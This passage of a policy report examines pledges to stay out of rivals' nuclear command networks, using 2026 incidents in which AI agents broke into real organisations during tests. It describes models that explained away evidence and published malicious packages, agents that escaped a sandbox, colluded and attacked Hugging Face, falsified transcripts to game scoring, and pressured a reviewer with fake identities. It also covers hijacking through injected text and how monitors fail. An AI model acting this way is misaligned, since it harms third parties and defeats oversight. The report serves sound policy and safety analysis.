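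Slow updates can keep an exploit working even if everyone knows about the flaw. Suppose AI finds every flaw in a warning computer within a year, but the computer gets new software only once every five years. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule would still give an exploit an 80% chance of surviving the next year. In the die example, that chance makes the exploit worth 4.29 and justifies waiting for stakes of at least 3.

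Defenders who know about a flaw they can't yet fix can still disconnect the machine or watch for attempts to use the flaw. Watching would lower the chance that an exploit keeps working after it is used more than the chance that it keeps working if left unused, so an attacker would have a stronger reason to save it for a serious crisis. Modernization could also make many exploits useless at once by replacing the computers they were written for.

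AI may therefore shorten the life of exploits much more at the commercial edge of NC3 than at its core. That would make a pledge harder to keep, because states would be tempted to use their access to suppliers and shared links early and to save their access to warning and launch systems for a war.

### Replacing what is lost

An exploit's short life matters less if a government can quickly replace it. Military planners thought this way before AI could write exploits. Tierney and colleagues estimate that the US Marine Corps would have to spend $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, or $5 million to $15 million per working weapon per year. The range is wide because it is uncertain how complex the weapons would be and how long vulnerabilities would last.

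The model needs one more quantity to include replacement. Let r be the chance that a state without a working exploit will have a new one by next year, and let U be the value of its position while it has none. It gains nothing this year, so

U = w[rV + (1 − r)U].

V is now higher than in the basic model, since a state that loses its exploit can make another. If the state gives up its present exploit but keeps the ability to make one, it loses V − U. As a share of V, that is

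(1 − w) / (1 − w + wr).

This share doesn't depend on the stakes, on stealth or on persistence. The table uses w = 0.9.

| Chance of replacement each year (r) | Value lost by giving up the present exploit | Chance of having a new one within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 99% |

If a state needs a long time to replace an exploit, giving one up is a real sacrifice, and its rival would be safer for some time even if the state later changed its mind. If the state can replace the exploit quickly, it loses little by giving it up, and the rival has little reason to feel reassured. The rival would care much more about the state's ability to make exploits. A pledge can hardly remove that ability, because a government needs the same models and skilled staff to find flaws in its own networks.

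A government that can replace an exploit quickly and easily also has less reason to save it for an emergency. In the die example with P at 0.95, raising r from 0 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 4 to 2.

### Getting back into an isolated network

An attacker who replaces a lost exploit must still get the new one to the target. The 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, spread to 30,000 workstations but didn't reach the critical systems, which were on isolated networks. Stuxnet did reach an isolated network, and it avoided detection for 17 months, partly because its designers kept the change in the centrifuges' speed from showing on the control panels.

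The slowest step limits how quickly a state can replace its access. Even before AI, the median time to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit was only 22 days in the collection of exploits from 2002 to 2016. If recruiting someone inside a supplier, or finding another way into an isolated network, takes three years on average, using AI to cut the 22 days to one would shorten the whole job by less than 2%. On that assumption, r for complete access would be about one in three, however quickly AI could produce exploits. The state would then lose about a quarter of the value of its position by withdrawing, and it would usually need years to get back in.

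The three-year figure is invented, and the public record contains too few cases to measure the real one. The time would also vary widely between targets. A state could probably return to a contractor's office network within days, since it is connected to the internet. In the core of NC3, existing footholds probably still matter more than the ability to make exploits, so a promise to withdraw from the core would be worth more to a rival than a promise to withdraw from the contractor's network.

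An intruder who has stolen passwords and hidden elsewhere in the network can also keep access after defenders fix the flaw that let them in. AI could prolong that access by finding a new flaw whenever defenders fix an old one, provided the intruder can still get instructions into the network.

A government that wanted to look cooperative could delete its malware from a rival's network but keep its way in, such as a tapped cable or an agent inside a supplier. With new exploits supplied by AI, it might regain access within weeks. A pledge would need to forbid keeping these routes as well as the malware, which is a reason to prefer a version that covers suppliers, as NTI's does.

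## Could an AI agent breach a pledge that its government meant to keep?

An AI agent could breach a pledge that its government meant to keep. This would most likely happen at the edge of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where suppliers' servers and shared links are easier to reach than a warning centre. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real organisations during tests that were meant to stay inside closed networks. Nobody had ordered the break-ins, and some developers found out only months later. Most of the break-ins began with a tester's mistake, and none of the known victims was military.

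A government that promises to stay out of a rival's NC3 will probably go on spying on the rival's army, ministries and arms makers. Autonomous intrusion agents would be useful for that spying, which would bring them close to networks the pledge forbids them to enter.

### Five ways it could happen

Even under the stricter pledge, which rules out all access, a government's agent could enter a forbidden network while pursuing a permitted goal. For example, the government asks whether the rival is moving its mobile nuclear missiles, and lets the agent search the army's fuel records. The records are inconclusive, but the agent finds a password stored with them and uses it to search the missile units' command network.

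The agent could also mistake a real system for part of a training exercise. Suppose a military unit trains it on a replica of the rival's radar network, and someone leaves the replica connected to the internet. While looking for a maintenance server in the replica, the agent finds a real one with the same name at the company that services the rival's early-warning radars, and breaks in as part of the exercise.

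Entanglement creates another danger, because conventional and nuclear forces may share a communications link. An agent might be ordered to collect conventional military messages at a satellite ground station that also carries nuclear orders. The agent would then breach the pledge by following its orders exactly, even though neither it nor its commanders had information about the station's nuclear role.

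A defensive agent could breach the pledge by following an intruder back into the rival's systems. It might find malware in its own side's warning network, trace it to the computer that controls it, and break in to shut that computer down. That computer could be in the rival's nuclear command post even if the rival did not plant the malware, since a third country could have taken over the computer and used it as a relay.

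Finally, a third party could hijack the agent. Language models receive instructions and data both as text, and can confuse the two. A militant group that wanted a crisis could plant a document containing instructions that add the rival's warning centre to the agent's targets. The rival might correctly trace the intrusion to the government running the agent but wrongly conclude that the government had ordered it.

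### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models entered other organisations' systems. All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, where a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The prompts also did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

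| Model | What it entered | What it did with signs that the setting was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Third parties' systems | Broke in after failing to abort its task; Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
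| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Internal research model | An unrelated company's application | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. It could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched, so it treated the attack as allowed and almost never checked whether it was. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

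The AI model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use worldwide, expecting a fictional employee to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it instead before the library removed it about an hour later. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) notes that the model had not known this company existed. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

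The model was capable of reading the evidence better than that. Anthropic's researchers showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only three cases, about 1%. Researchers also questioned the model at different points in replays of the incident. Soon after it committed to the attack, it admitted in up to 88% of replays that it might be affecting real systems, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did.

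In another experiment, the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which its output stated that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A flat statement that the target was a live computer on the public internet stopped it from doing so, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

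The internal research model did better, though perhaps by luck. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not, then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise, but in most replays of the run it kept attacking.

In July, Anthropic called the three incidents it then knew of closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. By September, it had come to see the models' conduct as misaligned, meaning that they did not act as their developers wanted, and it named two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no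 sign in these cases that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done.

The revised judgement is more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic than the first one. The company has also released the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do so against a real target.

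### The same mistake at other companies

In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that Google confirmed three similar break-ins from May. Its Gemini model was searching for information held by a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The model used basic methods to get into three real companies' systems and stopped when it identified them as real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the victims. Much of the detail comes from the Wall Street Journal, and outsiders can't check it the way they can check the Mythos 5 case.

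Meta's case is even less well documented. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a tester's configuration error for giving a model, Muse Spark, internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Willison (2026) also quotes OpenAI's account of a similar case, in which a model attacked a real website because its address matched that of the model's fictional target.

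The security company Irregular ran the tests in all these cases. According to CyberScoop, the company acknowledged that it had unintentionally made internet access available. Sabin's source said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The same could happen between a military and its contractors. The cases are better counted as one repeated mistake than as independent accidents, so they are little evidence of how often an agent will end up outside its test network.

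In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stresses that what happened was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That fairly describes how the models got online, but what they did next is more worrying. Models from three companies attacked a real organisation that had the same name as a fictional one.

### When the agents found their own way out

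Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors with a July incident at OpenAI, in which nobody had left a connection open. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It was testing several models on difficult hacking problems, and most of the activity came from a powerful model it had built for internal research. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found previously unknown flaws in a service inside their test environment, used it to reach the internet, and turned it into a message board for sharing discoveries. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

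The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had impossible problems, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would show how the scoring worked. Most already had the correct answer by cheating, but wrongly thought the scoring program would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. The attack did not improve their scores.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined quickly, although they realised it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI also quotes agents that refused to take part, and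 a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

In the same month, the UK's AISI had an incident after it deliberately gave its agents internet access to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. These were nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

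In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, using invented identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

The rate of nine runs in 43, or 21%, is not a reliable estimate for a military operation. Some prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within its rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

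### How well the cases fit the nuclear examples

The evidence is strongest for an agent breaching a pledge because it pursues its goal too far or misjudges its environment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they knew it was off limits. Mythos 5, Gemini and others treated real systems as part of an exercise.

Some evidence suggests that an agent could be hijacked. One OpenAI agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised it had no permission. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A message from an enemy might have the same effect. AISI's agent tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might carry them out, though AISI doesn't report that any did. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* describes flaws,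 since fixed, that could have let attackers trick Google's assistant into helping them steal data. No outsider is publicly known to have taken over a government's hacking agent.

None of the 2026 cases involved a link shared with nuclear forces. In the nearest parallel, Mythos 5 put a package in a shared place to reach one target, and the package ran on 15 systems unrelated to that target. No defensive agent pursued an intruder in these cases either. A government can reduce the danger of such pursuit more easily than the other dangers, by forbidding its defensive agents to act outside its own networks.

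None of this shows that an agent could get into the core of NC3. Nikita Gryazin says the same of the OpenAI case in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), but argues that the case does show why assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough. Gryazin recommends several layers of barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their role, which seems right. The models in the misconfigured tests mostly got in through weak passwords and similar lapses, which are probably more common in a contractor's office than in an isolated launch network.

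An agent that strayed could break even the lighter pledge, which forbids only effect operations. Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents overloaded one of OpenAI's own services until it stopped working. In a warning network, an outage like that would be an effect operation even if the agent had only been looking for information.

The test conditions exaggerate the risk in some ways. A military hacking agent would have to run without the safeguards that stop commercial models from hacking, but it could keep other protections. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on such problems. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software.

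Even a very low rate of unauthorized breaches could matter if governments run many operations. Suppose each such breach adds a 30% chance of an alarm, as cheating does in the baseline of the repeated-game model. If the two states' agents together had a 27% chance of causing at least one breach in a year, the yearly chance of an alarm would rise from 2% to 10%, and the pledge would last ten years on average instead of 50. The two states would reach that level with about 310 operations a year between them if one in 1,000 went astray, or about 3,100 if one in 10,000 did. Running 3,100 operations a year is a lot for human hackers, but perhaps not for agents that cost a few hundred dollars a run.

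### Malware has strayed before

A sceptic could reply that cyber weapons were spreading beyond their targets long before AI agents existed. Symantec, a security company, counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. NotPetya was much more destructive. According to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers released it in June 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread around the world, crippled the shipping company Maersk and even reached Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. Malware like this could infect a supplier to a rival's NC3 without any AI, and the government that released it would then have breached a strict pledge by accident.

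The sceptic can add that armed forces are more careful than AI companies' testers. American commanders keep lists of things their forces must not attack, and military lawyers review planned operations. A leaked presidential directive from 2012 required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, although a 2018 policy let others approve more of them. Because of such care, Stuxnet spread widely but did physical damage only where it found equipment arranged as it was in Iran's enrichment plant.

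By contrast, nobody gave the models in Anthropic's incidents a list of permitted targets. In July the company thought clear limits in the prompt would probably have prevented the break-ins, and Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation supports this. This is the best evidence for the sceptic's view. The OpenAI case counts against that view, because hundreds of agents there understood that they had gone beyond their task but continued.

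### What changes when the agent chooses the path

Reviewers could have read Stuxnet's code before its release and learned which equipment would trigger it. They can read an autonomous intrusion agent's orders, but the agent has not yet decided how to carry them out. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, and a lawyer who approved the exercise at the start would have had no reason to ask about a security company that the model had not yet encountered.

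Stuxnet checked for the right equipment in the same way on every machine, whereas an agent has to interpret a written limit and weigh it against its goal. Anthropic's researchers measured how quickly such a limit can stop influencing a model. They added a reminder to the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

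A nuclear pledge written into an agent's orders could lose its effect in the same way during an operation lasting many hours. The result may overstate the risk, since the model was already well into an attack, and a limit given at the start might have kept it from attacking at all. Repeating the limit before every action would probably also help, but not if the agent doesn't know it has entered a nuclear network.

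Testing an agent gives less assurance than testing ordinary malware, because an agent can act differently in the same situation. For example, the internal research model stopped in the real incident but carried on in most of the replays. Even an agent that passed a hundred tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of almost 3%.

Unlike NotPetya, an agent can also notice that it has reached the wrong place and withdraw, as Gemini and some of OpenAI's agents did. A well-trained agent might recognise a nuclear supplier's name and leave, whereas malware that spreads by itself will enter the supplier's network as readily as any other. This response was far from reliable in the 2026 cases, but if developers can make it reliable, agents could cause fewer accidental breaches than the malware they replace.

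When an agent strays, its government may not know. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company didn't find it until August. Neither of the two victims the company had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July had not learned how significant this was.

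Supervisors who rely on an agent's own account may also misread what it is doing. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Monitors that watch and block actions in real time did catch this behaviour reliably. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, apparently to fool the scoring program rather than people. A government that had to tell a rival what its agent had done would want more reliable records.

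The most dependable limit is one that the agent cannot reinterpret, such as a filter on its outgoing connections that blocks every address belonging to the rival's NC3. But a government can block only the addresses it knows, and a rival keeps many of them secret. One option that Levite and colleagues considered is for each state to give the other a list of systems to leave alone. This would partly solve the problem, but the list would also tell the other side's hackers where to look, and it would probably leave out shared links that the owner didn't want to reveal. Without such a list, a person approving each of the agent's steps might not recognise a nuclear system either.

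## Would a rule that only humans may order such attacks be enough?

A rule that only humans may order cyberattacks on a rival's NC3 would not be enough, because governments could still order attacks to gain secret access. The rule would limit the breaches that AI agents cause by accident, but it might not prevent them if officials approve only a goal and let the agent choose its targets.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

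In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published two versions of such a rule in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The proposals came out of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in which both took part, and which Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened since 2019.

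Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang proposes a red line against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and another against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. Jiang also wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so they can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, which also include a hotline for AI incidents.

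The understanding Trump and Xi reached in November sounds similar but is looser. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. A government could easily argue that an agent quietly gaining a foothold in a warning network is not a major military action.

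### What a person could still order

A rule that only humans may initiate such attacks would still let a general order an AI agent to enter a rival's early-warning network, plant software that could blind it, and wait. Even if the general had read the plan and lawyers had approved it, a rival that found the software would have as much reason to panic as if no rule existed.

*Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) proposes rules that would forbid the general's order. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wrote the brief with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It followed three years of talks among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Under its "Prohibition on Offensive AI Capacities", the five states would promise not to develop, deploy or use AI to harm, disrupt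 or gain unauthorized access to one another's nuclear capabilities. They would also promise not to carry out cyberattacks on NC3 or on crisis communication channels.

The main difference is that Sisson and Jiang would regulate who starts an attack, whereas the Future of Life Institute would regulate what happens to the rival's network. A ban on access to that network or effects on it can cover both an attack the general orders and one by an AI agent that strays from its instructions, while a rule about who gives the order covers only the agent's attack.

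The institute's wording does not clearly cover accidents, though. The main promise applies to AI used "with the intent" to cause harm, disruption or unauthorized access, so a government whose agent strayed into NC3 could say that it had no such intent. The separate promise not to carry out cyberattacks has no such condition, but an agent merely reading some files might not count as an attack. The negotiators could fix this by removing the reference to intent and making each government responsible for whatever its agents do.

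A rule requiring a human order would also be unusually hard to check. Defenders who find a foothold may be able to work out what the software did, but they can't see whether a person ordered it. A government accused of breaking the rule could clear itself only by admitting that it had attacked its rival's NC3 on purpose, while admitting an accident would mean confessing to a violation. Under a ban on access, deliberate and accidental intrusions are both violations, but the accident is less serious, so a government has more reason to admit it.

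The rule's main advantage is that governments might accept it. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) examines which nuclear-style safeguards could apply to military AI, and expects commanders to welcome those that protect their control, such as proof that an order is genuine, and to resist those that constrain the orders they can give. This rule mostly protects their control. No leader wants an agent to start a nuclear crisis by itself, so in the repeated-game model the gain from breaking the rule would be close to zero, and the states would hardly need to enforce it.

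But a state gives up so little by promising that only humans will order such attacks that the promise gives its rival little reassurance. The promise would be useful alongside a ban on access or effects, but a poor substitute for one. NTI (2025) reports that its scientific advisers have a similar worry about launch decisions, where keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient".

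### Rules about the tool

Some members of the dialogue and other experts would restrict the use of AI instead. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official in the American delegation, responded to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* by suggesting an addition to the 2024 Biden-Xi statement. The two countries would pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. The pledge would bar the general from sending an AI agent but not from sending human hackers.

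Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recommends a narrower commitment, in which states would promise not to deploy "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" against NC3. These are systems that could run a whole campaign that would now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months. The article argues that a complete ban on such agents is unlikely to succeed because they would be too valuable. A promise limited to NC3 would require states to give up less, but human teams could still use AI for everything short of running the campaign.

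Both ideas depend on distinguishing AI-enabled hacking from other hacking, which the victim often couldn't do. A stolen password works the same way whether a person or a model typed it. Kahl also acknowledges that military systems with AI look much like those without it, and that the openness needed to check compliance could expose weaknesses or help spies. As hackers come to use AI for most of their work, Kahl's pledge would become harder to distinguish from a ban on all interference, and it would then be simpler to ban all interference.

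### Four wordings and five cases

The table shows how four possible wordings would apply to five cases, on the assumption that a link shared with nuclear forces counts as part of NC3 and that each government is responsible for its own agents.

| Case | No effects | No access | No AI-initiated attack | No access, plus a duty to report accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst uses AI to find a flaw in a rival's warning system and stores it | Allowed | Allowed if nobody entered the system | Allowed | Allowed if nobody entered the system |
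| An agent tasked against air defences enters a shared link | Allowed unless it disrupts or alters something | Breach | Unclear | Breach, and the government must report it |
| A defensive agent pursues an intruder into the rival's NC3 | Breach if it shuts anything down | Breach | Depends on whether a standing order counts | Breach, and the government must report it |
| A third party hijacks an agent and attacks NC3 | Breach if it causes an effect | Breach | Breach only if "human" means an authorised official | Breach, and the government must report it |
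| AI finds a flaw in a component that both sides use | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

All four wordings let the analyst keep the flaw if the analyst searched a copy of the software that came from somewhere else. If a spy stole that copy from a contractor, NTI's version might forbid the theft, since it protects known suppliers, but it would not forbid the search. The Future of Life Institute's ban on "developing" AI for unauthorized access might cover the search. But a government looking for flaws in its own similar software would use the same tools in the same way, so compliance would be almost impossible to verify. A state could therefore keep its pledge while preparing exploits to use if it later decided to break the pledge.

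The shared link shows why Jiang wants a common definition. A person ordered the operation against the air defences, but nobody chose to enter a nuclear link. Two governments could both accept the rule and still disagree about whether anyone had broken it, because one could say that a human initiated the operation and the other that the agent initiated the entry into the nuclear link.

For the defensive agent, the dispute would be about when the order was given. A government might have ordered its agents months earlier to pursue every intruder. If that counts as a human order, the rule forbids very little, because a government could issue a standing order for almost anything. If it doesn't count, the agent has to stop at the edge of its own side's networks and ask a human for an order.

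Read literally, the human-order rule would permit the hijacked agent's attack, since the hijacker is human. The rule therefore has to name the officials who may give the order. Under the other wordings, a government would be in breach even if someone else had taken over its agent. An exception for hijacking would give every cheater an excuse, though refusing one may seem harsh. Torges recommends checking cryptographically that orders are genuine and limiting how much of a force one compromised part can reach. For a hacking agent, that limit could mean giving it only the tools and passwords it needs for its approved targets.

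None of the wordings covers flaws in components that both sides use. Suppose a government's AI finds a flaw in an operating system that runs on both sides' warning computers. The government can tell the maker, so that everyone gets a fix, or it can quietly protect its own machines and keep the exploit for use against the rival. The duty to report accidents doesn't help, because finding a flaw is not an accident and nobody has broken in. The states could add a duty to disclose flaws in shared components, but few intelligence agencies would agree to it, because they would also lose their exploits against every other target that used the same component.

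The ban on access with a duty to report deals best with the three cases in which an agent does something unintended. But a government can report only the accidents it knows about, and several AI developers took months to notice theirs in 2026.

### When a person approves only the goal

The American experts in the dialogue have already defined "meaningful human control" in a glossary published by Brookings (2024). The definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. It also requires that the weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, make effective control possible. The definition is unofficial, and the Chinese experts wrote a separate glossary.

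The rule is hard to apply to an autonomous intrusion agent. An officer who sends an agent to look for the rival's mobile missiles has made a conscious decision, which meets part of the definition. But the agent hasn't yet chosen which computers to enter, so the officer doesn't know enough to judge whether entering them would break the law or the pledge.

The main public US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities. Its rules for physical weapons are still a useful model. A weapon must finish its task within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Operators need a clear way to switch it off. Most autonomous weapons need a new review by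 senior officials if their intended targets change substantially.

On a network, the equivalent of an area is a set of targets. A person can't sensibly approve everything an agent does. Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the run that led to a break-in, and at 30 seconds each, a reviewer would have needed almost 16 hours to approve them. Requiring approval before the agent enters each new organisation's systems is more practical. In that incident, a reviewer could have asked why the model was about to enter a security company's database. But the model had also published a malicious package in a public library without choosing who would install it, so approval would also have to cover anything that can spread.

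Approval can also become a formality. Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese delegation who also replied to Sisson, warns that humans in many supposedly supervised systems provide little more than symbolic oversight. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that an AI's request for a person to approve or veto a particular strike comes far too late in the process. A person reviewing a hacking agent's attack would have the same difficulty, because the agent has already selected the target and may have written the summary that the reviewer reads. That summary would repeat any mistake the agent had made about what the target is.

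Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, adds that steps that each look harmless can together cause serious harm. When the agent in the earlier example moved from fuel records to the missile units' network, a reviewer who saw only its last request might have approved it. The reviewer needs the history of the operation, and advice from someone who knows which of the rival's conventional systems may also serve nuclear forces.

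Spying needs this supervision as much as sabotage does. Sun suggests that some intelligence and surveillance systems could eventually work without constant human control, since they don't directly kill anyone. That may be reasonable for a drone that takes photographs, but on a network, spying agents may be the most likely to enter NC3 by accident.

Time limits on approvals would make someone reconsider an operation when circumstances change. An officer might approve an operation in a quiet month, and the agent might still be at work when a crisis begins. If the approval expired after three days, the agent would have to stop unless someone renewed it. Operations could still be useful within that limit, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network in 15.4 hours in its median run. The limit would be a greater burden on spying that lasts for years, and officials who had to renew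 an approval every three days might soon do so without reading it.

A government can cut off an agent running in its own data centre, but it has less control over software that the agent leaves in a rival's network. Just Security describes "agentic implants", which are small AI models or supporting programs that make decisions on a compromised machine without outside guidance, and reports that Google has already found early versions of such malware. If an implant reached an isolated warning network, a stop order might never get to it. Its designers could give it an expiry date, as Stuxnet's designers did by programming it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. But the implant could still be active if a crisis began a week before it was due to expire.

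The rule would also have to specify which humans may give the order. In August 2026, a US presidential memorandum ordered a programme under which private companies could carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, with government oversight. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents. The programme is not aimed at governments, but officials are to assume that a group has no connection to a government unless the intelligence agencies can clearly show one. A company's AI agent could therefore pursue hackers who secretly work for a nuclear-armed state. The order would come from a human, the company's employee, but Sisson presumably has someone else in mind.

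NTI's 2023 recommendation is stricter, since it reserves approval for officials who can order nuclear use. That is a sensible standard for a deliberate attack on NC3, but a president doesn't have time to review thousands of operations that might reach it by accident. For those, the limits have to be built into the system that runs the agent.

### Limits the agent can't argue with

Oktenli recommends enforcing permission outside the AI model, at the point where it acts, so that an enemy can't bypass the check by manipulating the model. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed period and abort if no authorization arrived. How much an agent could do without approval would depend on the target. It might collect low-risk information by itself but need a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. For a restraint pledge, entering a possible nuclear system should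 count as high-stakes even if the agent only reads data.

Military planners may object to the delay. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, a cycle that includes a human decision runs at human speed, however fast the AI does the rest, though people should still make most decisions. The objection is strong for defence inside a government's own networks, where an intruder could do damage before anyone reads an alert, but much weaker for operations in a rival's NC3, which can take years to prepare. A government could let its defensive agents act at once inside its own networks and require a person's approval before the agents operate outside them.

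The system must also be able to identify which networks are off limits, and the Future of Life Institute lists the secrecy of NC3 among the obstacles to its framework. The rival could provide a list of these networks, but the list would guide hackers and might seem to imply that any network not on it is acceptable to attack.

India and Pakistan have accepted a version of this trade. Under an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. But the lists cover places such as reactors and enrichment plants, most of which are large buildings that a satellite can photograph. The address of a warning computer is much more useful than the location of such a building to an attacker who didn't already know it.

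An incomplete list could still help. In the earlier example, agents had a 27% chance each year of causing at least one breach, and the pledge lasted ten years on average. If a list prevented half of the breaches, the pledge would last about 16 years on average. The owner might list only systems that the rival has probably found already, or add decoys so that the rival learned less from the list. Too many decoys would put large parts of the ordinary military off limits, and the rival would probably stop respecting the list.

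Alternatively, the owner could put a marker inside each protected system, where only an intruder would see it. The International Committee of the Red Cross is working on a similar digital emblem for the computers of hospitals and aid organisations. An agent that found the marker would leave and report the mistake. Markers would reveal less than a list, but a hostile intruder who found one would know it had reached something valuable. The owner might cheat by marking conventional systems too. An agent designed to obey text it finds in an enemy's network would be easier to hijack, so the filter outside the model would have to recognise the marker.

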